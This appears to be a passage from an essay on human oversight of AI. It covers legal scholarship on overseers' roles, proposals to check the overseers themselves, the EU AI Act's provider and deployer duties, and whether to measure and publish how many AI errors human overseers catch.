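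*Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, lists several roles for people in the loop besides correcting errors, such as keeping a system running when the software fails, explaining a decision to the person it affects, and slowing a process down. The water plant's operator could take over if the AI stopped working, even if that operator seldom noticed a bad recommendation. These roles are a reason to have people there, but they don't justify telling the public that those people will catch the AI's mistakes. The paper recommends that lawmakers state which role they intend a person to fill.

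In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that human overseers are unreliable and proposes checking them as well. He draws on how democracies control officials, through limited terms, collective decisions and a duty to give reasons. In a security operations centre, this could mean rotating the analysts who review closed alerts and testing them with staged attacks.

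The AI Act partly addresses the complaint about blame, because it places oversight duties on providers and deployers, not on the individual overseer. A large company that breaches Article 14 or 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act does not stop an employer from disciplining the overseer after an accident, but the employer cannot meet its own duty simply by naming an overseer. California's law on AI-drafted police reports, by contrast, requires the individual officer to sign to confirm the facts.

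The Act does less about Green's first point, since neither article expressly requires anyone to measure how many of the AI's errors the overseers catch. That number varied widely in the experiments with baggage screeners and security analysts, so Green has good reason to ask for evidence about each tool and task. Qualification in reactor inspection already comes close to providing such evidence, although it may never test whether analysts can find a crack that the software missed.

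Public approval, the second part of Green's proposal, suits a welfare agency better than an airport, where publishing the miss rate would help smugglers. A parliamentary committee could examine the figures in private, but passengers would still have to trust its judgement.
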